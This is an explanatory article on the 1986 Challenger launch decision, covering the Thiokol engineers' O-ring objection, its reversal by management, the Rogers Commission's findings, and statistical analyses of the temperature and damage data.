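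People who have accepted a risk may still refuse to accept more of it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned of a catastrophe in 1985, told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly "under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions within the range of past flights. He was comfortable because tests had shown that the rings could keep contact with the metal during the first fraction of a second after ignition. The forecast for 28 January 1986 was far colder than any past flight, and he did not have the same confidence about launching in it.

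## How was the Thiokol engineers' objection to launching Challenger overturned?

Thiokol's engineers raised their objection after NASA asked about the cold. At about 1 p.m. on 27 January 1986, after the launch team had called off that day's attempt, Marshall asked its contractors whether anything would prevent another attempt in 24 hours. Mulloy's staff checked the booster equipment that had temperature limits, mainly some batteries and a fuel module, and found no problem. The O-rings had no temperature limit to check. But Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor under Mulloy, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold and what it had said about it after flight 51-C, and the colleague telephoned the company in Utah.

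The Rogers Commission reconstructed the next 22 hours from testimony, notes and faxes. It had no recording of the crucial call because, Mulloy told the commission, Marshall did not tape its teleconferences. The witnesses agree on most of the events and their order, but disagree about who prompted what and what certain remarks meant. Times are Eastern, two hours ahead of Utah.

At about 2:30 p.m. Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motors at Thiokol, called Boisjoly and several other engineers together, and they talked for an hour. Ebeling later said that they were "very adamant about their concerns" because the forecast temperature was far below any they had experience with or had qualified the motor for. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalled that the engineers spent the day persuading their own engineering managers not to launch below 53°F (12°C), then hurried to prepare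 their charts. He was motivated by what he had seen when he helped inspect the joints from 51-C, the coldest launch until then.

Ebeling also rang Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's booster motor project and its senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald obtained the latest forecast, which gave a low of 22°F (−6°C) at around six in the morning and 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time of 9:38. He passed it to Utah and asked for Lund, the head of engineering, to be involved, because he thought this should be an engineering decision and not one for programme managers. He told the Rogers Commission that he also asked the engineers to recommend a specific launch temperature and justify it. This was sensible advice, but it meant that Thiokol would have to defend a specific temperature as well as its general concern about the cold.

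### The 5:45 call

McDonald could not reach Mulloy, so he went through Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, who arranged a telephone conference for 5:45 p.m. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, was at home on a poor line, so Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had to repeat much of the conversation to him. Nobody at NASA had the charts. According to the commission's chronology, Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon.

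Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay. Reinartz, who had listened from his motel near Kennedy, told the Rogers Commission that he had heard only questions that the right people needed to look into. They agreed to hold a second conference that evening with charts and more participants.

Lovingood suggested bringing in Lucas, the director of Marshall, and James Kingsbury, Hardy's superior, and planning to take the matter to Levels II and I. At about 6:30 he called Reinartz at the motel and told him that if Thiokol persisted, they should not launch and Reinartz should alert Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II.

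Reinartz did not alert Aldrich. When Sally Ride asked him at the hearing whether anyone had recommended doing so, he said no. After Lovingood described the phone call, Reinartz agreed that he had received the advice earlier in the evening, but said he had wanted to understand the problem fully before involving Level II. Lovingood said he had expected a delay and wanted Aldrich ready for it, but he "never told Stan, if we don't delay the launch then go to Arnie." Even Lovingood, who wanted to escalate, thought Aldrich needed to hear about a schedule change rather than a dispute over a part whose failure could kill the crew.

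At about seven, Reinartz and Mulloy told Lucas and Kingsbury about Thiokol's concern. Lucas asked them to keep him informed. Lovingood had suggested that the two directors take part in the next call. Reinartz could not recall passing this on, and neither director took part.

### The case for waiting

The second conference began at 8:45 p.m., half an hour late because the faxes were slow. The commission listed 34 participants in Utah, Huntsville and Florida, who could hear but not see one another. Thiokol's page of conclusions had not arrived when the engineers began to speak.

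Boisjoly worried that cold would delay the sealing of the primary O-ring, bringing it closer to the period when the secondary ring was a less reliable backup. At ignition, gas pressure has to push the primary ring across its groove and into the gap it seals. For roughly the first 170 milliseconds, the joint has hardly begun to open, and the secondary ring is well placed to stop the gas if the primary ring leaks. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, the joint opens and the secondary ring becomes less reliable.

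He argued that a cold ring would be harder, and compared the difference to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge." It would also shrink a little, so the metal would squeeze it less tightly, and the grease around it would thicken and slow its movement. He also said that after 51-C he had seen grease between the rings that had turned jet black, over an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in another.

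One of Boisjoly's charts came unaltered from Thiokol's briefing at NASA headquarters the previous August. It covered the risk that a burnt primary ring would leave no working seal behind it. His new material concerned the cold, and he had less evidence about its effects. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness", and he said he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rings spring back. Somebody on the line objected that flight 61-A had also shown blow-by, at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C had been much worse.

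Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. He later explained that the engineers did not know how far below that they could safely go and were "concerned with the unknown". No one from Thiokol spoke in favour of launching. Boisjoly was pleased because he had helped prepare the recommendation and thought it was the right outcome.

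### Marshall's reply and Thiokol's veto

Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation because Kilminster was the Thiokol manager who certified the boosters as ready. Kilminster said he could not recommend launch against his engineers' advice.

Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol's conclusion had surprised him, because after 51-C the company had judged it acceptable to fly again while expecting the same kind of damage. He responded that blow-by had occurred in warm weather as well as cold, so the data did not tie it to temperature. He also argued that if the cold did slow the primary ring, gas would reach the secondary ring at once and press it into place before the joint opened. Boisjoly and Mulloy therefore agreed that the primary ring might seal late, but disagreed about whether it would be late enough to matter.

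Other remarks caused more trouble afterwards. McDonald remembered Mulloy complaining that Thiokol was trying to set new launch commit criteria the night before a launch, and asking when they would ever fly. Newspapers quoted Mulloy as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said the quotation was out of context but accepted that he might have used some of those words. He said he had meant that a 53-degree rule could delay launches until April and needed careful thought. He could not remember whether he had said it during Thiokol's private discussion later that evening or afterwards, and believed that only the people in the room at Kennedy had heard it. The immediate delay would probably have been shorter. McDonald recalled Marshall's resident manager saying that mornings would probably be back in the fifties by Thursday, two days later.

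Reinartz asked Hardy for his opinion. Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, though he remembered saying he was "somewhat appalled" by how the company had interpreted some of its data. He supported Mulloy's assessment but added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection.

Boisjoly, McDonald, Mulloy and Reinartz all remembered Hardy saying this, and the NASA managers took it seriously. Reinartz had worked with Hardy for 25 years and said Hardy meant exactly what he said. Mulloy testified that he could not have decided to launch without Hardy's support. Lovingood thought everyone from NASA agreed that they should not launch if Thiokol recommended against it.

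In practice, then, Thiokol had a veto, and by about 10:30 p.m. it had used it. The launch could not go ahead unless the company withdrew its objection, even if Thiokol failed to convince Mulloy that the joint was dangerous or lost the argument about soot.

However, the veto belonged to Thiokol as a company, and Kilminster spoke for it. Mulloy said he did not get involved in conflicts between a contractor's departments. He had also noticed that Kilminster had based his refusal on the engineers' recommendation rather than his own judgement, and he took this to mean that Kilminster had not yet had time to think through the discussion.

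### Half an hour on mute

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Witnesses disagreed about whether NASA had asked Thiokol to reconsider. In a closed session on 10 February, McDonald told the commission that "Thiokol was directed to reassess all the data" because NASA did not find the recommendation acceptable. Mulloy denied giving any such direction. Two weeks later, under oath, McDonald was no longer sure that NASA had directed the reassessment, and thought its negative comments had prompted it. Lund remembered Marshall rejecting Thiokol's reasoning and asking the company to consider some other thoughts. Probably nobody gave an order, but those comments were easy to hear as a request.

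Just before the line went quiet, McDonald said that Kilminster should consider Hardy's point about the secondary ring. NASA managers Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz took this as support for launching, or at least a point in its favour. McDonald insisted that he had described both good and bad news, to be weighed in choosing a safe temperature. The pre-flight leak check pushes the secondary ring towards its sealing position and the primary ring away from its own, so cold would slow both but do more harm to the primary. McDonald conceded that he had never told the conference outright that he opposed the launch.

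The discussion was meant to take five minutes but lasted about thirty. Around ten engineers stayed in the room in Utah with four senior managers: Lund; Kilminster; Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space division; and Jerald Mason, the most senior person there. According to Boisjoly, Mason began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson realized that the managers were moving toward approving the launch, and kept arguing against it.

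Thompson put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he realised he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease from 51-C and the lighter traces from the warmer flight, then stopped too. Boisjoly did not remember anyone else in the room speaking up, on either side.

Mason recalled that the managers discussed the facts and accepted that the primary ring might move more slowly and let some gas past. But nobody could show a direct link between temperature and damage, and tests had shown that a ring with a large piece cut out could still seal. Mason thought the test result had not come across earlier in the evening. He and Lund both described the managers' final review as calm and rational. The facts did not settle the matter, so in their view somebody had to make a judgement.

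Mason then asked Lund to swap his engineering hat for his management hat. Less than two hours earlier, Lund had presented the recommendation not to launch, and Boisjoly and Thompson were relying on him to hold to it. He joined Mason, Kilminster and Wiggins in deciding to recommend launch. In a later account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly added that Mason had quietly asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that only the four executives voted.

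Boisjoly told the commission that nobody had asked for his views on the final chart and that he disagreed with parts of it. He accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. He had run out of ways to argue, and he left the room "feeling badly defeated".

### What Thiokol sent

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read the new recommendation from a handwritten page. Hardy asked for it in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it at 11:45.

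In its fax, Thiokol accepted much of what Boisjoly had said. It agreed that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might pass the primary ring than on 51-C. But it gave three reasons for launching: the temperature evidence did not conclusively predict blow-by; a ring could erode three times as much as on 51-C and still seal; and if the primary ring did not seat, the secondary one would, because the gas would reach it before the metal parts moved.

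The last of these reasons conflicted with the joint's Criticality 1 rating, which ruled out counting on the second ring. Mulloy told the commission that the joints on Challenger had been Criticality 1R, not 1. He and Hardy read the official entry as applying only after the joint had opened. Ride objected that NASA's top managers had approved the Criticality 1 rating. She said engineers might have good grounds for relying on a second seal, but they should not be able to return to relying on it on the eve of a launch without a review by someone at that level.

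### McDonald at Kennedy

McDonald was in a room at Kennedy with Mulloy, Reinartz and two others, and could not hear the discussion in Utah. He assumed the caucus was taking so long because the engineers were calculating how far below 53°F they could go. Meanwhile, he argued with NASA.

McDonald thought the motor was supposed to work between 40 and 90°F (4 and 32°C), and he doubted that anyone had tested every part even for that range. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be about 55°F (13°C). McDonald called this reasoning "asinine" because so much propellant holds its heat for a long time, and the outside of the motor could sit in extreme cold for hours before the average changed by more than a few degrees. Mulloy saw no logic in McDonald's accepting 40 degrees if Thiokol's own engineers thought anything under 53 was unsafe.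 Rogers later said that 40 was at least more logical than 30.

McDonald also suggested waiting until late afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50°F (9 to 10°C). The others told him that NASA had considered this and rejected it because of weather or visibility at one of the emergency landing sites across the Atlantic.

When Kilminster returned with a recommendation to launch, McDonald was surprised that NASA would accept it at such a low temperature. He testified that, as the senior Thiokol manager present, he had expected to have to sign it and had said he would not. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald corrected newspaper reports that his superior had overruled him. He had declined to sign because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who had the data.

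After the call ended, McDonald argued again for a delay. He warned that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. He said that if he were launch director, he would cancel for three reasons: the O-rings, the ice on the pad, and the storm at sea, which was driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore. He recalled the NASA managers answering that these were not really his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity. Reinartz, however, recalled that McDonald had offered the ice and the sea as further reasons to consider a delay if the O-rings were not enough, and had not asked to take the matter to anyone else.

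### The call for dissent

Before the conference closed, Reinartz asked everyone on the line a final question, and nobody spoke. He remembered asking whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's recommendation. Mulloy remembered him asking for any further comments, which is an easier question to leave unanswered.

The engineers in Utah stayed silent after making their case twice and watching their managers decide. McDonald, who had not heard the caucus, thought their silence might mean that they had re-examined their data and satisfied themselves. Lovingood assumed it meant that everyone at Thiokol now agreed. He had seen engineers disagree many times and would not have taken the first recommendation as unanimous, but he took the second one that way, "perhaps incorrectly", he said.

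There was also doubt outside Utah. Hardy testified that he had discussed the data with several of his key advisers at Huntsville during the caucus and that none of them disagreed with his reading of it. But Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Hardy that Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer who had taken part in the conference, had held the opposite view about the seals.

Mulloy maintained that he never knew the engineers still objected. "I didn't hear a single engineer say it is unsafe to fly 51-L," he said. That may be literally true, since they had discussed the evidence and its gaps and recommended a minimum temperature. But he had heard that recommendation and then heard it reversed within half an hour. Neither he nor Reinartz could recall another case of a contractor recommending against a launch and then changing its mind. Either of them could have asked Lund or Boisjoly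 directly what had changed.

### Why the dispute stopped at Marshall

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. They told him that the recovery ships would be out of position and that NASA would probably lose some parachutes and other booster parts. Aldrich asked what the equipment was worth, and Mulloy gave a figure close to a million dollars, according to McDonald, who came in partway through the call. They also briefly discussed the ice but did not mention the O-rings, which McDonald supposed they had covered before he walked in.

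Mulloy cited the rules to explain why he told Aldrich about the parachutes but not the O-rings. He had to discuss the weather at sea because it was outside an advisory limit. The joints had no temperature limit, which was itself part of the problem, and Mulloy judged that nobody needed a waiver. He therefore considered the O-rings "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved."

Reinartz confirmed that the decision not to go to Level II was his. The table shows how far the news travelled before the launch.

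| Person | Position | What he heard |
|---|---|---|
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | At 7 p.m., that Thiokol had a concern; at 5 a.m., that it was resolved. He also saw the fax |
| Jack Lee | Deputy director of Marshall | At about 8 a.m., that Thiokol had first opposed the launch and then recommended it |
| Arnold Aldrich | Level II | The recovery ships and the ice |
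| Jesse Moore | Level I | Nothing of Thiokol's objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director at Kennedy | Nothing of Thiokol's objection |

Lucas first told the commission that he would have been concerned if Thiokol had advised against launching. Rogers pointed out that Thiokol had done exactly that. Lucas then acknowledged hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at the company had initially recommended not launching below 53°F. He did not tell Moore or Aldrich, because Reinartz had described the matter as settled and because Lucas was not in that reporting line. Kutyna criticized Reinartz's choice of whom to tell, saying that someone who wants to report a fire does not go to the mayor. He asked Mulloy whether, if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about a wing falling off an airliner, he wouldn't at least mention it to the pilot.

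Inspectors on the launch pad also did not report low booster temperatures up the organisation, for much the same reason. On the morning of the launch, they pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and read about 9°F (−13°C) on the right one and 23°F (−5°C) on the left. NASA later corrected these figures to 19 and 33°F (−7 and 1°C). The inspectors were there to look for ice, doubted the lowest reading, and knew of no limit that it broke. The Mission Management Team met at nine and discussed the ice but apparently not the O-rings, and Challenger lifted off at 11:38.

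Telling Aldrich might not have stopped the launch. Reinartz argued that Level II would have asked whether the contractor recommended launching and whether Marshall's engineers agreed, and by midnight the answer to both was yes. The effect would have depended on how Reinartz described the discussion. Hearing only that Thiokol had recommended launch after discussing temperature would not have worried anyone, but it would have been harder to dismiss the news that its engineers had wanted a 53-degree minimum and that their managers had withdrawn it after half an hour in private. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the engineers' recommendation. He said this in hindsight, but Aldrich also pointed to a written requirement that critical problems be reported to Level II and through it to Level I.

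### Who had to prove what

Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he switched from an engineer's role to a manager's. Lund said that the burden of proof had shifted that evening. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He did not realize until several days later that "the roles kind of switched."

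McDonald had the same impression. At ordinary readiness reviews, Marshall had pressed him hard over very minor defects and made him explain why each was safe, which he thought was right. On 27 January he found he had to show that the hardware was not ready. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that the engineers had to prove their case "beyond a shadow of a doubt".

No engineer could have met that standard. Feynman told Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail in the cold, he would have been wrong, because five of them did not. Boisjoly had reason to think that the cold made failure more likely, and under the usual rule that was enough to hold a launch until someone showed otherwise.

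Mulloy and Lovingood denied that anyone had reversed the rule. Mulloy said he challenged any conclusion that did not seem to follow from the data, whether it was for or against launching. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the commission, asked Mulloy what he would have done if Kilminster had recommended launching simply because the engineers lacked solid data. Mulloy said he would have questioned that recommendation too and insisted on a sound basis for flying.

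This defence has some merit, since a good reviewer would ask why the limit should be 53 degrees and not 40. But the fax that Mulloy accepted at the end of the night rested partly on the claim that the temperature data were inconclusive. Ride asked him whether he had thought he had the data to show that the joint was safe at these temperatures. "No," he answered. "All I did was recite the data that we had available to us".

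By 11 p.m. both sides accepted that nobody could say precisely what the cold would do. Under the normal rule, that uncertainty was a reason to delay, but this time the launch went ahead. This could happen without Mulloy, Hardy or anyone else intending to change the rule. Once Thiokol's managers believed they needed proof to maintain their objection, they gave up a veto that NASA had been prepared to respect.

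### The commission's findings

The first of the Rogers Commission's four findings about the decision was that the process had a serious flaw. The commission said a well-run system would have drawn attention to the growing doubts about the joint, and that the launch might well not have taken place when it did if the readiness reviews had clearly reflected the views of most of Thiokol's engineers and some of Marshall's. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it went further and called a launch that day "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The more cautious wording seems better supported, since headquarters had heard a good deal about O-ring damage the previous August and let flights continue.

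The commission's second finding was that NASA appeared to have waived launch constraints at the expense of safety. This concerned the months before January more than the teleconference. In its third finding, the commission was troubled by Marshall managers' apparent habit of trying to contain serious problems and solve them internally. Reinartz's decision not to call Aldrich about the O-rings fits that description, although he believed he was following procedure.

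The commission's fourth and harshest finding was that Thiokol's management had given in to Marshall's urging and gone against its own engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer." The testimony firmly supports the claim that management went against its engineers. Whether Marshall urged the reversal depends on how one interprets Mulloy's and Hardy's comments, and both men denied urging it. The commission inferred that the managers wanted to please a customer, but none of the four who made the decision admitted this in the testimony it quoted.

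## Did the evidence available that night justify stopping the launch?

By the end of the teleconference, both sides accepted that cold would slow the O-rings, but they did not agree that a slow ring could let enough gas through to destroy the shuttle. Nobody had fired a motor with its joints below freezing, so both sides had to reason from warmer flights and laboratory tests.

### The case for each side

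The engineers argued that a cold, stiff O-ring would seal late. Flight 51-C, at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst blow-by they had seen in a field joint. The forecast for Challenger was at least 24 degrees Fahrenheit colder, and they had no flight data to show how much worse the blow-by would be.

The engineers' best laboratory evidence came from tests Arnold Thompson ran in early 1985. He squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates 0.030 inches apart, somewhat more slowly than a joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when he stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second. But if these results applied directly to a motor, the joints should have leaked on most warm days too, and they had not. The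 test left out gas pressure, which probably supplies much of the force that pushes a ring into place.

The managers had replied that 61-A had blow-by at 75°F, that a deeply cut ring still sealed in tests, and that the secondary ring would back up a slow primary one. The blow-by on 61-A was a fair challenge to the engineers. The cut-ring tests were less relevant because they measured how much damage a ring could survive, not how fast a cold ring would move. Mulloy testified to the Rogers Commission that the 27 full-scale tests of damaged rings and grooves were all run at ordinary temperatures.

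Mulloy had better evidence from two tests at 30°F (−1°C), in which a full-size ring sealed in time when gas pressure rose about as fast as it would in a motor. But the ring was in a test fixture, not a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included both the rings and the putty was at 40°F (4°C), in a development motor.

### Counting the undamaged flights

To tell whether cold made field joint damage more likely, the managers needed to count the cold and warm flights that came back without damage as well as those with it. The Rogers Commission found that they had compared only the flights with damage. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F, with two damaged joints at each end of the range, so there was little sign among them that temperature mattered.

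The table arranges the commission's data by temperature. Each flight had six field joints, three on each booster, and two nozzle joints.

| Joint temperature | Flight | Field joints damaged | Nozzle joints damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 51-C | 2: erosion and blow-by | 2: blow-by |
| 57°F | 41-B | 1: erosion | 1: erosion |
| 58°F | 61-C | 1: erosion | 2: erosion in one, blow-by in the other |
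| 63°F | 41-C | 1: heating | 1: erosion |
| 66°F | STS-1 | 0 | 0 |
| 67°F | STS-6 | 0 | 2: heating |
| 67°F | 51-A | 0 | 0 |
| 67°F | 51-D | 0 | 2: erosion |
| 68°F | STS-5 | 0 | 0 |
| 69°F | STS-3 | 0 | 0 |
| 70°F | STS-2 | 1: erosion | 0 |
| 70°F | STS-9 | 0 | 0 |
| 70°F | 41-D | 1: erosion | 1: erosion and blow-by |
| 70°F | 51-G | 0 | 2: erosion and blow-by |
| 72°F | STS-7 | 0 | 0 |
| 73°F | STS-8 | 0 | 0 |
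| 75°F | 51-B | 0 | 2: erosion, blow-by in one |
| 75°F | 61-A | 2: blow-by | 1: erosion |
| 76°F | 51-I | 0 | 1: erosion |
| 76°F | 61-B | 0 | 2: erosion, blow-by in one |
| 78°F | 41-G | 0 | 0 |
| 79°F | 51-J | 0 | 0 |
| 81°F | 51-F | 0 | 1: heating |

STS-4 is missing because its boosters sank. NASA's online copy of the commission's table gives 80°F for STS-3 and 67°F for 41-G, but the data statisticians use give 69°F and 78°F. These differences do not affect the comparison that follows.

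All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had field-joint damage. The commission counted damage on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but the count should be three of nineteen, excluding STS-4. If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 23, the chance that they would include the four coldest is (7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20), or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the temperature cutoff was chosen after seeing the data. Even so, the commission had good reason to say that the full record looked very different from the damaged flights alone.

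Leak-check pressure does not explain why the cold flights had more damage. All four came after NASA raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew more holes in the putty and could have produced a false link between cold and damage. But among the fifteen flights tested at that pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones.

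The ground tests are harder to reconcile with the idea that cold alone was enough to damage the joints. The commission's table lists eight test firings at 63°F or below, the coldest at 40°F, and none damaged a field joint. Before these firings, workers assembled the motor on its side and then smoothed the putty, which may have removed the holes that let hot gas reach the O-rings. Cold may have caused damage mainly in joints where the putty had already failed.

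### Estimating the risk

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the 23 flights to estimate what someone could have predicted for Challenger. They estimated how the probability of O-ring damage changed with temperature, using a method called logistic regression.

A straight line would be a poor way to do this, because if it slopes far enough it gives probabilities above 1 or below 0. Logistic regression works with odds instead. If the probability of damage is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Odds can be any positive number, and their natural logarithm can be any number at all. The model assumes that this logarithm changes along a straight line with temperature *t*:

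ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bt*

If *b* is negative, damage becomes less likely as the joint gets warmer. The fitted values of *a* and *b* are those that make the observed record most probable. One version treats the six primary rings in a flight's field joints as separate trials, each with the same chance of damage. That gives 138 rings, nine of them damaged.

*Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Toronto, refits the model to these data and finds *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156. The commission lists Challenger's joint temperature as 31°F (−1°C), so the prediction is:

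1. Logarithm of the odds: 5.085 − 0.1156 × 31 = 1.501
2. Odds: e^1.501 = 4.49
3. Probability: 4.49/(1 + 4.49) = 0.82

The model predicts an 82 percent chance of damage to each ring, or about five damaged rings out of six. At 70°F (21°C), the predicted chance is less than 5 percent.

The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. In the same regression, Simonoff (1999) found that each extra degree Fahrenheit reduced the odds of damage by about 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 19 percent. At 31°F, this uncertainty gives an interval of about 16 to 99 percent for each ring's chance of damage. The estimate in the Toronto notes rose from 82 to 99 percent when recalculated with a rival textbook's version of the data, which counts damage slightly differently.

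The National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit published a similar calculation in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988). The calculation counted only erosion and allowed for the leak-check pressure, which had no clear effect once temperature was in the model. The estimated probability of erosion at 31°F was 95 percent per joint, with a 90 percent interval from about 50 to 100 percent.

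Even these wide intervals assume that the same curve holds well below the coldest flight, where there are no flight data to test it. The flights spanned 28 degrees, from 53 to 81°F, and the prediction extends 22 degrees below that range. Many curves would fit the flight data about equally well but give different predictions at 31°F. For example, rubber might stiffen more sharply than the curve implies, or gas pressure might seat a cold ring, as it did in the two tests at 30°F.

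The prediction is also for damage, and all seven flights with damaged field joints landed safely. To estimate the chance of disaster, the committee broke the failure into steps. It multiplied the 95 percent chance of erosion by a 29 percent chance that gas would also get past an eroded primary ring, then by a 29 percent chance that this gas would erode the secondary ring. This gives about an 8 percent chance per joint that the secondary ring would erode. The committee also needed the chance that an eroded secondary ring would fail, but it could not estimate this from the flight data because no secondary ring had ever failed.

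The answer depends heavily on that missing number. If an eroded secondary ring fails one time in twenty, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is about 2 percent. If it fails three times in ten, the chance is about 13 percent, and if it always fails, nearly 40 percent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the risk of catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent, and said that waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced this lower bound to 2 percent.

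Boisjoly and Mulloy had argued about the secondary O-ring, the backup seal. A regression that night would have strengthened the case that cold damages the O-rings, but it could not have shown whether the backup would hold.

### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to make their case. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he wrote that they had the right theory but that none of their 13 charts related temperature to O-ring damage. The charts gave launch temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A, and left out 92 percent of the temperature data. With so few flights to compare, one warm flight with blow-by seemed to refute the engineers' argument.

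Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have shown. It plots each flight's temperature against a damage score that combines erosion, heating and blow-by. The score is 11 for 51-C and 4 for 61-A, and the points climb steeply towards the cold end. He claimed that with such a chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation*. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so the article is partly testimony. Its most important claim is that the engineers did not have the data for Tufte's chart. They knew the calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, along with much else, in September 1985 and received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because an O-ring warms and cools slowly.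 The air was at 64°F (18°C) when 51-C took off, but Thiokol calculated that its O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) because of several days of cold before the launch.

Wujek (1995), in *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis*, also reports that the temperatures were not available before the accident, but his source is again Boisjoly. A statistics textbook's *Case study* instead says the engineers presented a plot of only the damaged flights because they thought the others held no information about temperature. That is hard to reconcile with Tufte's inventory, in which no chart related temperature to damage.

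Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte measured the wrong thing. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in time, so they looked at blow-by, which is direct evidence of late sealing. Before Challenger, only 51-C and 61-A had blow-by in the field joints. The soot on 51-C was black and had spread at least twice as far around the joints as the light grey soot on 61-A, which covered only 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers based their argument on how bad the blow-by was on each flight, which a count of damaged flights would not show. This explains their choice of charts, but their evidence was still thin. Two flights can suggest a trend, but Robison and colleagues concede that this is not a very strong argument by itself.

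Some of the article's criticism is mistaken. It says Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, but the commission's table labels the whole column as joint temperature. It also attributes the 0.171-inch nozzle erosion to flight 61-A, but that erosion occurred on 51-B.

Tufte was right about the statistics, because the undamaged flights contain most of the evidence that temperature mattered. Robison and colleagues make the better argument about blame. NASA and Thiokol could have assembled the temperatures at any time in the year after 51-C, and both organisations were responsible for doing so, rather than a few engineers with an afternoon to prepare. The managers who said that temperature made no difference had not plotted the flight data either.

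Tufte was probably too confident that his chart would have stopped the launch. A good chart would have undermined the claim in Thiokol's final fax that the temperature data were inconclusive, but not the fax's other two reasons for launching, the margin for erosion and the secondary ring. *From Tog on Software Design*, on the designers' website AskTog, goes further, saying the chart would have changed the engineers' message to "you will kill everyone aboard." The chart could not have supported that message, because every flight plotted on it had returned safely.

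### Proof of danger and proof of safety

The engineers could not prove that Challenger would be lost. They had a physical reason to expect the O-rings to seal more slowly in the cold, a laboratory test that supported it, and one cold flight with alarming soot. Even the full flight record and the regression would have indicated a good chance that the shuttle would survive.

The managers could not show that the launch was safe. Only the two tests at 30°F came close to the forecast conditions, and those tests lacked the putty and the moving metal of a real joint. The coldest test firing had been at 40°F, and no flight had launched with its joints below 53°F.

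NASA's rules required evidence that a launch was safe. Marshall's rule on launch constraints, in a 1980 letter, required a fix or a good reason to expect that the problem would not recur on the next flight. Thiokol's fax could not meet that standard, because in it the company predicted that the problem might recur and be worse. The evidence was therefore enough to stop the launch under the normal burden of proof, though not if the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail.

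Every temperature limit that either side could defend with flight data was far above the forecast. The evidence did not show that the engineers' limit of 53°F was the right one, since that was also the temperature of the flight that had frightened them most, and Mulloy was entitled to question it. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers privately thought that no shuttle should fly until someone had fixed the joint, but NASA had rejected that view in August, so they felt they had to name a temperature. The commission's data suggest that trouble became likely below about 65°F (18°C).

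Launching by mistake could have killed the crew, while delaying needlessly would have lost about two days, by the forecast McDonald had heard. Even a 2 percent risk from the cold would have justified waiting that long.

### How much is hindsight?

Hindsight makes the effect of temperature look more obvious than it was. Knowing that a field joint failed makes it seem natural to count only field joints. If nozzle joints are included, ten of the nineteen warm flights had damage, and the contrast with the cold flights is much weaker. It was reasonable to treat the two separately, because the nozzle joint had a different design and a more reliable secondary seal. But in 1985 the nozzle joints were damaged more often and more severely, and they were getting much of the attention.

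Temperature was also one of several suspected causes. Damage had appeared in different joints and at different places around them, which made the engineers suspect the putty. It softened in Florida's humidity, and its behaviour may have varied from batch to batch. The engineers asked for tests of the putty, but Robison and colleagues say nobody approved them. With only seven damaged flights and many possible causes, one of those causes could easily correlate with the damage by chance.

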